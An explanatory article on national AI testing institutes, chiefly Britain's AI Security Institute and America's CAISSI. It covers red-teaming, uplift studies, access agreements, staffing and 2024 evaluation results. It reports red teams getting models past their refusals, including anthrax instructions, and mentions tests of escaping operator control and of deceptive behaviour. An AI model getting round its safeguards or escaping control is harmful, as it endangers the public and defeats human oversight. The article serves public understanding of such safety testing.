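# Government AI red-teaming and safety evaluation: how national institutes build technical capacity with industry and universities

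## What government AI testers do and what they lack

A government AI testing programme is a team of public employees that examines AI models for abilities and weaknesses that could lead to serious harm. A model is the trained program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the teams concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They test whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a chemical weapon, and whether the developer's safeguards prevent such use. Some teams also study whether a model could escape its operators' control. The results go to ministers, security agencies and the developers, and some reach the public.

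Britain opened the first government institute for testing AI in November 2023. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, says its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries with similar institutes.

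An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), compares this work to car safety testing, in which a federal agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data and sets national standards. But AI testers can't buy an unreleased frontier model the way that agency can buy any car on sale, because the model exists only on its developer's computers. They also have no agreed standard for how much hacking ability is too much, and in most countries no official can order a recall.

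### The basic terms

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. A tester might give the model a practice website with a planted flaw and see whether it finds the flaw.

Safeguard red-teaming tests whether a model can be made to help with harmful requests. Safeguards are the training, filters and account controls meant to prevent such help, and a red team deliberately tries to make them fail so that the developer can repair them. In a session observed by The New York Times, four UK AISI experts eventually got a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, which it had at first refused to do. This proved that the safeguards failed, but other tests are needed to determine whether the instructions would have worked or gone beyond what is available in a library.

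An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. For example, twenty students might plan a laboratory experiment using the internet and a chatbot while twenty others use only the internet. A biologist then marks all forty plans without knowing who had the chatbot. The comparison group is essential because much dangerous information is already online. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* sets out plans for studies of this design on hacking and on crime, with less skilled people as the subjects.

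Elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test through prompts, tools and computing budget. A student given ten minutes and no scrap paper will score lower on a mathematics exam than the same student given three hours, paper and a calculator, and an examiner would learn little about the student's ability from the lower score. Poor elicitation is dangerous in safety testing because it makes a model look safer than it is.

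In pre-deployment testing, outsiders test a model before its public release, while the developer can still make changes. But the testers have little time, and the developer may keep adjusting the model, so the version they test may differ from the one the public gets.

### Who holds what

Companies have the frontier models and most of the computing power needed to run them, and they employ most of the people who understand them. The UK AI Security Institute's *About* page lists priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Its staff can use these programmes for their own experiments and to run models that anyone may download, but not to run closed frontier models, because developers keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on their own machines.

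It is less clear how much testers know about how companies build their models. UK AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety measures but not their training data and methods. Either way, testers mostly examine a finished product from the outside.

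Universities have research methods and subject experts. An uplift study is an experiment on human subjects, which psychologists have long known how to design. Judging whether a model's answer about a pathogen is correct takes a microbiologist. Most AI companies employ few psychologists or microbiologists.

Governments bring classified knowledge of threats and the authority to convene. A security service may know which techniques a criminal group is using this year, and a company usually will not. UK AISI, for example, grew out of a 2023 meeting that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak argued for a public tester on the grounds that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

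Companies still decide which outsiders may test their models, and a tester that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to go easy on it. UK AISI says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which is some evidence that it has not been lenient. But it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

### One evaluation from request to publication

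In an imaginary case, a company plans to release a model, M, in six weeks. A government institute wants to know whether M could help a small criminal gang break into a hospital's network.

The institute first asks the developer for access. UK AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), and CAISSI also works through voluntary agreements. The two sides then agree on which version the testers will see, for how long, and who may read the results. For M, the institute gets two weeks with a version that the company has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would hide the ability being tested. All the outside help at this stage comes from the developer. Other governments can also interrupt access. In September 2026, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite,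 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI, and access returned after 17 days.

Testers next design tasks, starting from the threat. For cyber risks, UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's technical authority on the subject, to identify harmful scenarios, then defines the abilities a model would need to make each one possible. For risks from autonomous systems, its staff use fault tree analysis, a method from the nuclear and aviation industries that works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In the imaginary case, the institute divides the hospital break-in into finding an exposed machine, exploiting a flaw in it and moving on to the patient records. It writes 40 tasks across these stages, from beginner's exercises to problems that would occupy a professional.

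An institute gets the most outside help when building its tests. The security agency supplies the scenario, and university researchers and contractors write many of the tasks. Working professionals attempt the same tasks so that the institute knows how hard they are. The institute also does not have to write its testing software from scratch, because UK AISI gives away its framework, Inspect, which several other national institutes use.

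On the first run, M solves 12 of the 40 tasks. The engineers then improve the instructions, let M run programs and read the results, and give it more computing time per task. After this work, called elicitation, M solves 21. M itself has not changed, so a score means little without a description of the elicitation behind it. Even the higher score is a lower bound on what M can do, because criminals will have months with the released model and the institute has two weeks. The developer's engineers can help by explaining which settings suit M.

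Automated tasks also tend to miss the most a model can do with a skilled user. UK AISI therefore adds what it calls expert probing, in which specialists in cyber security and AI work with the model on open-ended problems. Among other things, they look for the least human help the model needs to finish a task.

Scoring is simple when a task has a definite end, such as retrieving a hidden password, but testers must still choose which success rate to report. Suppose M succeeds at one task in 3 attempts out of 10, a rate of 30%. If the attempts are independent, a gang that can try ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The right figure to report depends on whether the target would notice the failed attempts, which is a judgement more about hospitals and gangs than about M.

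Testers need a way to grade models' written answers. To test whether models comply with criminal requests, UK AISI put a large set of questions to a variety of models and had another language model sort the replies into substantial help, unsubstantial help and refusal. The institute acknowledges that the test covered only text and one question at a time, and that it measured whether a model complied, not how much the advice would have helped a criminal. Subject experts also write the marking scheme and check a sample of the automatic grades.

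The institute then sends its findings to the company in enough detail for its engineers to reproduce each failure. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, described the usual response to The New York Times: "They try to fix it, report something back to us." The company tightens M's filters, and the testers try again and get through less often. The company then releases M on the planned date, which the institute could not have prevented. The institute gives ministers and security agencies a fuller account, which may be more useful than the report to the company because defenders can start preparing for what M makes possible.

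The last step is publication, which is optional. The institute publishes a few pages with the overall scores but withholds the tasks, which would lose their value if later models were trained on them. It also withholds anything that would help an attacker. UK AISI's public agenda, for example, lists dual-use science (research with both beneficial and harmful applications) as one of its main areas of work but gives no details of that work. Academics and other institutes can then help by repeating the tests, if someone gives them the material. In the United States, they have had little to work with lately. ABC News carried a report in November 2026 that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August.

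### Three kinds of institute

Some institutes test models themselves, some coordinate the work of others, and a few bodies have legal powers over developers.

UK AISI and CAISSI are the main testing institutes. The British one was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to the government's register entry for the *AI Safety Institute*. Its focus narrowed when it became the AI Security Institute. Ministers described the new focus to the UK Parliament as serious AI risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026, the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department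 at the centre of government, and the official page of the *AI Security Institute* now places it there.

The American centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its present name in autumn 2026, after an executive order replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", or SI, in federal usage. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security and assesses both American and foreign systems. It also has the diplomatic job of guarding against what NIST calls burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

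The United States handles classified cyber testing separately. An executive order of June 2026 gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) authority to set a secret threshold of cyber ability and to decide which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before selected partners receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because one office writes and applies the standard, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

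France's coordinating institute, INESIA, joins existing state laboratories and agencies without creating a new legal entity. Japan's AI Safety Institute likewise links ministries and agencies, and it publishes guidance on how to evaluate models. Coordinating existing bodies is a cheaper way to start than hiring a full team of testers, but it limits the coordinator to the skills and free time its partners have.

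The European Commission's AI Office is the clearest case of a body with legal powers, since the European Union's AI Act allows it to demand information and evaluate models. Britain may move in the same direction. The government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026, with detailed rules to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), who criticises the amendment in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to require tests.

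The main bodies as of December 2026:

| Body and earlier names | Host | Role | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK AISI); AI Safety Institute until February 2025 | Cabinet Office, Britain | Tests models and safeguards, researches remedies | None of its own to compel access; ministers sought inspection and testing powers in October 2026 |
| CAISSI; US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI until autumn 2026 | NIST, US Department of Commerce | Leads unclassified testing, helps industry write voluntary standards | None; works by voluntary agreement |
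| National Security Agency | US Department of Defense | Sets and applies classified cyber thresholds | None under the June 2026 order; developers choose to take part |
| AI Office | European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models | Can demand information and evaluate models under the AI Act |
| INESIA | French prime minister's office and economy ministry | Coordinates existing state laboratories and agencies | None |
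| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Coordinates ministries, writes evaluation guidance | None |

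## Building a technical team inside government, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 Britain's technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD that April to join. The government had just chosen Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to build a full research team.

The Foundation Model Taskforce, led by Ian Hogarth, began with £100 million and later became UK AISI. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers first presented the money as a way to help Britain adopt safe AI, according to a later statement to the UK Parliament. On 7 September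 2023 they renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its role in evaluating risk.

### From taskforce to institute

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as "a start-up inside government" in its first progress report. This was true mainly of its leadership and its speed of hiring. Hogarth came from outside the civil service, and Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, became director and led the officials. Otherwise the Taskforce was an ordinary part of its department. The Treasury controlled its spending in the usual way, the department's top official answered for its accounts, and its staff followed the normal rules on conflicts of interest.

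The advisory board included two leading AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, as well as the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who was also the prime minister's joint representative for an upcoming AI safety summit.

Hogarth measured progress by the researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June 2023 to over 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October, then more slowly to 168 in January 2024. This measure is crude because five people with two years each count the same as one person with ten, and a professor who comes in one day a week may count as much as a full-time engineer. The May 2024 progress report gave a headcount instead.

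The early hires came from universities and companies. Yarin Gal became research director but kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research. Other recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and AI safety non-profits. In October 2023 Jade Leung arrived from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of advanced AI. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, followed early in 2024. According to the AI Safety Institute's third progress report, a possible recruit had told Hogarth in July 2023 that he might never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hogarth used such names to attract others, and the report invites readers to apply if they would like to work with Irving and Leung.

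The Taskforce published its first report only eight weeks before the summit and needed results before it could finish hiring, so it also brought in outside organisations. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex coding model, ran the work at Trail of Bits, a cyber security firm. By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partners, including Gryphon Scientific for biosecurity and Apollo Research for deceptive behaviour in models, and by February 2024 it had more than 20. Contracts like these supply skills within weeks, but they could not replace permanent staff because much of the knowledge leaves when the contract ends.

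On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that the Taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute. The summit opened six days later at Bletchley Park with the Taskforce's ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on the risks of AI, and nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The companies' agreement probably mattered more to the new institute than the declaration did. Several of the companies had promised early access in June, but the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report shows that the Taskforce was still working to secure it just before the summit.

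The AI Security Institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In May it had just over 30, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). The institute now reports more than 100 technical staff.

### The American unit inside NIST

The United States announced its own AI safety institute during the week of the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, which does not regulate companies. In February 2024 the department added a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to help develop guidelines and tests.

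A consortium lets a small staff draw on many specialists without hiring them. Companies are also used to working with NIST on technical standards, and they have little to fear from an agency that can't fine them. But the specialists work for their own employers, some of which make the models under test. The unit also still needed its own experts for confidential testing, since a developer will not show an unreleased model to 200 organisations that include its competitors.

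The American centre also had less direct access to decision-makers than its British counterpart. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, while the head of the American centre works in an agency within the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, credits the centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but reports that its evaluations had little influence on the government's decision to restrict two Anthropic models. Neither federal officials nor companies have to act on its advice.

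Transformer also reports that the Commerce Department's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with the centre's work on safety. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, or to the departments that handle defence and diplomacy. A bill before Congress would order a study of the options. A move might give the centre better facilities, but would not by itself give it the power to demand a model from a company.

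Closeness to a head of government is also risky because a new leader may not care about the last one's project. UK AISI has avoided this problem so far. It has operated under three prime ministers from two parties, and its funding has grown.

### How the institutes recruit

Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join government the Taskforce's hardest challenge. In his words, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The British institute has nevertheless raised pay well above normal civil service levels. It does this by adding a technical allowance to an ordinary base salary, outside the government's pay framework for digital and data jobs. AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for its red team lists these yearly rates:

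| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level the allowance makes up almost half the total. The government also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, which adds about £21,600 a year at that level.

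AI companies pay the most sought-after researchers far more than the institute does. The institute caps pay at £145,000 for everyone except senior leaders. The New York Times puts that cap at about $195,000 and reports that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages. Even a $2 million package is about ten times the cap. The yearly gap may be smaller, because company packages often consist largely of shares that employees receive over several years. The gap is also smaller for junior researchers than for famous ones.

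The institute could afford to raise its pay ceiling. If 100 people all earned the current top rate, their salaries and pensions would cost about £17 million a year, roughly a quarter of its £66 million budget. Civil service rules and political caution probably explain the ceiling better than a lack of money. But no likely increase would let the institute match the companies' best offers. Paying 100 people $2 million each would cost about £150 million a year, more than twice its budget.

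Access to computing also attracts researchers. Retraining a model or studying its internal workings requires large numbers of specialised chips, which universities often lack. Hogarth said he aimed to give government researchers the same resources as those at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. The government researchers began with help from the data science team in Downing Street. The Taskforce then supported the creation of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with thousands of these chips. The institute now has priority access to £1.5 billion of public computing, though the programmes also serve academics and other parts of government.

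In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, where many AI researchers live and few want to leave. It also hoped the office would help it work more closely with the Americans. The red team's advertisement does not mention San Francisco. It offers London or, for some roles, government offices in six other British towns and cities, so researchers abroad would have to move to Britain to join that team.

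Some people come on secondment, a temporary loan from an employer to which they later return. This suits experts who would not resign a good job for a government post. In 2023 the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in AI decisions, came on secondment to help design tests of AI's effects on society. Governments can also lend staff to each other. The British institute's agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024 provided for transfers of experts, and an agreement with Canada a month later created routes for secondments. A loan from a non-profit raises few difficulties, but someone seconded from an AI developer might have to evaluate a product made by the company they will return to.

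Security checks slow recruitment and rule some people out. Every red-team recruit must pass a criminal record check and basic vetting before starting, and some jobs require further vetting. The institute also strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check. In its job advertisement, it encourages applicants of any nationality, since there are too few specialists to recruit only from Britain. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, is an American who came after studying at Harvard. Vetting may limit how much secret material some foreign recruits can see, and therefore which threats they can study.

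The strongest attraction may be access to unreleased models. Staff at a testing institute may see the next models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas a researcher at OpenAI can study OpenAI's but not Anthropic's, and most academics can study neither. No private employer could easily offer the same range of work. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, when the company considered the model too dangerous to release. Unlike pay, this access comes from the companies, and the institute can lose it quickly, as the 17-day interruption in September 2026 showed.

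These attractions have been enough to build a strong team. Cavanaugh and Camilleri criticise other parts of the British approach but count the recruitment of top technical people on lower salaries among its successes.

### Money and staff compared

Britain's AI Security Institute has much more funding than CAISI. It gives its budget as £66 million a year, about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May 2026. Transformer put CAISI's funding at about $15 million for the year, so the British institute had almost six times as much. The New York Times had put CAISI's funding at about $10 million. The two CAISI figures differ because of a $10 million loan over two years from a federal fund for modernising technology, which adds $5 million a year to the $10 million from Congress.

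UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. This doesn't give an exact number for CAISI because sources differ on UK AISI's size. The New York Times reports roughly 100 employees, while the institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff alone. CAISI probably has about thirty people, or slightly more. In a team that size, the loss of two or three specialists could stop work on a whole type of risk.

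Transformer reports one sign that the difference affects results. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. But developers choose what to include, and CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately. The comparison also can't separate the effect of money from that of better access or different tests.

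The budgets of UK AISI and CAISI may both rise. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, nearly two years' spending at the current rate (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). A bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that committee rules then allowed. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that this would let the centre do much the same work "a little bit better". Another draft would authorise $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI's current yearly budget.

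### Movement between institutes and companies

Supporters of exchanges between government and industry argue that they spread skill. Paul Christiano's career fits this claim, because the British and American governments both gained from experience that neither could have provided. He led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended, then co-founded the non-profit from which ARC Evals grew. In 2023 he joined the British Taskforce's advisory board, and by July 2026 he was head of AI safety at CAISI.

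Expertise has also moved between the institute and other parts of government. Ilott, who directed the Taskforce and then the institute, went on to lead a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Adam Beaumont joined the institute from GCHQ as interim director in 2025.

But the institute's staff come for what some call a "tour of duty", so it must keep replacing them. Krueger returned to academic work after about six months. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in testing AI for social harms, joined in October 2023 and had left her post as a research director by February. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would step back as chief technology officer because of personal circumstances (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She became vice-chair, no longer full-time,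 and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Beaumont's post also changed hands, and by November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

Testers who move to a company can improve its internal testing. They also know which tests the government is likely to run, and the company could use that knowledge to prepare a model for those tests without making it safer in general. An institute can reduce this risk by changing its tasks regularly, but this makes results harder to compare over time.

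Critics worry more about independence. Testers who own shares in a company, or hope to work there, have a reason to judge it leniently. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the Taskforce. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026, so he probably missed a large gain by selling. The sale removed his most direct conflict of interest, but selling shares doesn't remove conflicts that come from friendships with former colleagues or the hope of a future job.

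Two later moves show why people's next jobs matter. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute had tested. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, the former vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, also joined Anthropic, to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science.

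A government department had reviewed Clifford's two roles and approved safeguards. In *AI safety and ARIA governance*, a letter of 4 September, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2026) called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest and asked what checks the government had made. Clifford gave up the ARIA post three days later. He described this as his own decision, but *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) cites a Guardian report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The case shows that a department can approve safeguards for a conflict of interest that Parliament finds unacceptable. It is not evidence that anyone softened a test result, because Clifford had been an adviser, not a tester.

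In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes the decision partly to hostility towards Anthropic. If a past job at a leading developer disqualifies candidates, the government cannot hire many of the people who know most about frontier models.

Hiring staff from AI companies does not seem to have made UK AISI lenient toward those companies. Two of its leaders, Leung and Irving, had worked at OpenAI, but its red team still broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and reported the problem. A better test would compare its results for its leaders' former employers with those for other companies, but too few results are public.

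The need for access probably creates more dependence on AI companies than staff members' career interests do, and no hiring rule can remove it. Britain is now adding a financial tie in a related field. The Treasury's October package includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will detect biological threats and is separate from UK AISI, but the same government will be testing these companies' models while relying on their credits for part of its defence against disease.

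## The first tests of unreleased models, 2024

During 2023 the British government obtained several promises of early access to new models, but it never publicly defined what access meant. In June, Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would let British researchers see new models early, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. The Bletchley summit in November brought in more companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its DeepMind laboratory, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

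Official accounts of what these companies had promised differ. The UK government wrote in its summary of the summit that they and a number of countries had agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release. Ministers were less specific in a statement to the UK Parliament, saying that the companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing", which a private contractor could have supplied, although ministers also welcomed commitments to let the new institute test models before release. The government published no detailed terms, so a company could release its next model without showing it to any government and still believe it had kept its promise.

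UK AISI began pre-deployment testing in the months before February 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. But that spring Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, and Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model.

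Anthropic did provide access to its next major model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before releasing it in June 2024. UK AISI tested a near-final version and shared the results with US AISI. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this access was probably shallow, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The post's argument relies on Anthropic's silence, so it is weak evidence that the access was shallow.

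The two institutes had announced a partnership on 2 April 2024. They agreed to test models jointly and to share research findings, model access and staff. This gave US AISI a way to learn about unreleased models before it had its own agreements with developers.

### What an access agreement covers

US AISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would research ways to measure and reduce risks, and US AISI would suggest safety improvements, working closely with UK AISI. NIST published this outline but not the agreements. The outline sets no minimum testing time, doesn't define a "major" model and mentions no power to delay a release.

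UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes more fully what testers need from such an agreement. The institute was trying out three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report. If the results are worrying, staff spend one to two weeks adapting the tests to the model, developing new attacks and examining some of its work by hand. The most thorough level takes several weeks and includes full expert red-teaming and sometimes an uplift study. If a company offers ten days of access, testers therefore have time for little beyond automated tests.

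The version of the model matters as much as the time. UK AISI wanted both the version meant for the public and one that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wanted to switch other safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the testers choose). Testers also need to talk to the company's engineers and see its own results, so they can tell whether a low score reflects the model or a mistake in their set-up.

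Companies and the government institutes that test their models both have secrets to protect. UK AISI used one code name for each company and another for each test, and gave sensitive information only to named staff who needed it. In return it wanted guarantees that companies would not log its test questions, which they could otherwise use in training. Feedback creates a similar problem, because a company must understand a weakness to fix it, but a full explanation would reveal how the test works. UK AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that affect national security.

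Tests under an agreement of this kind do not give a model a pass or a fail. UK AISI considered the science too young to certify any model as safe, and stressed in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

### Results on public models, May 2024

UK AISI published its first results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which covered five models that the public could already use. The institute labelled the models by colour instead of name and declined to say which companies had made them, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

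The institute tested models' hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. It took 83 from a competition for high-school students and 12 from one for university students, and had experts write another 10 privately. The best models solved more than half of the school exercises but made little progress on the university ones. They did about as well on the private exercises as on the public ones, so they had probably not just memorised published answers.

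In chemistry and biology, the models answered more than 600 private questions in their own words. Experts with PhDs or relevant work experience answered questions from the same set, with web search and up to an hour per question. Most models did about as well as the experts. However, the questions tested knowledge, not laboratory skill, and the comparison group was small, with only two experts answering each basic biology question.

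UK AISI also gave three of the models software tasks to do without human help. Two of them completed 20–40% of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour. Neither completed any of the longer tasks, some of which would take an expert up to 20 hours. They often made sensible plans but then failed to test their work or correct early mistakes.

The safeguards were weak. UK AISI prepared one fairly simple attack for each of four models, and every model then complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The attacks used only the kind of access ordinary customers have. They did not substantially reduce accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, which suggests the harmful answers could be accurate too. Even without an attack, one model complied with up to 28% of the institute's private harmful questions.

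The hacking scores soon went out of date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by December 2025 models could complete half of apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

### How the joint tests worked

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024. In December they published a second joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) on o1, which OpenAI released on the 5th of that month. In both cases the institutes gave the company their initial findings before it released the model.

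Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and interpreting the results. US AISI used mostly public benchmarks, sets of tasks that other researchers can repeat. UK AISI relied more on private tasks, which are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

In most tests the model worked as an agent. Software sent it a task and a list of tools, and the model replied with a command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and returned the output. This continued until the model finished or reached a limit. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises from professional-level competitions, each model had ten attempts at each exercise, with up to 100 messages per attempt.

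The table gives the main scores. The figures after ± are one standard error, which indicates how much a score might change with a different selection of similar tasks. "Non-expert" tasks suit someone like a software engineer who knows little about security, and "apprentice" tasks suit someone with one to three years of professional security experience.

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
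|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, single attempt | US AISI | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
| Cybench, any of ten attempts | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% ± 8.0 | 35% ± 7.6 |
| Non-expert hacking tasks, any of ten attempts | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice hacking tasks, any of ten attempts | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, average score | US AISI | 57% ± 7 | 46% ± 5 | 48% ± 4 | 49% ± 7 |
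| Software engineering, single attempt | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning, single attempt | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The Claude test covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the model with its June 2024 predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though they did not run every test on every model. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* adds that METR, a non-profit evaluator, separately assessed the model.

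The upgrade brought little measurable change in hacking ability. On Cybench, the differences between Claude and the best comparison models were smaller than the measurement error. UK AISI used 47 tasks, 32 of them private. At apprentice level, Claude solved about one more task out of 14 than its predecessor. Specialists also gave Claude hints and corrected its course on three tasks it had failed alone, but it still completed none of them.

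In biology, US AISI tested Claude on 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. Claude did worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, planning DNA cloning and reading scientific figures, and matched them on reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts when it could write and run programs, but scored well below them when it couldn't. UK AISI also tested biology but withheld its results.

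US AISI tested AI development with nine tasks in which the agent had to improve a machine-learning model. The starting model counted as 0% and the best human result as 100%. Claude averaged 57% and its predecessor 46%, but the difference was not statistically significant. UK AISI used 14 groups of tasks in software, machine learning and general reasoning, just over half of them adapted from METR's. Claude's clearest gain was in general reasoning.

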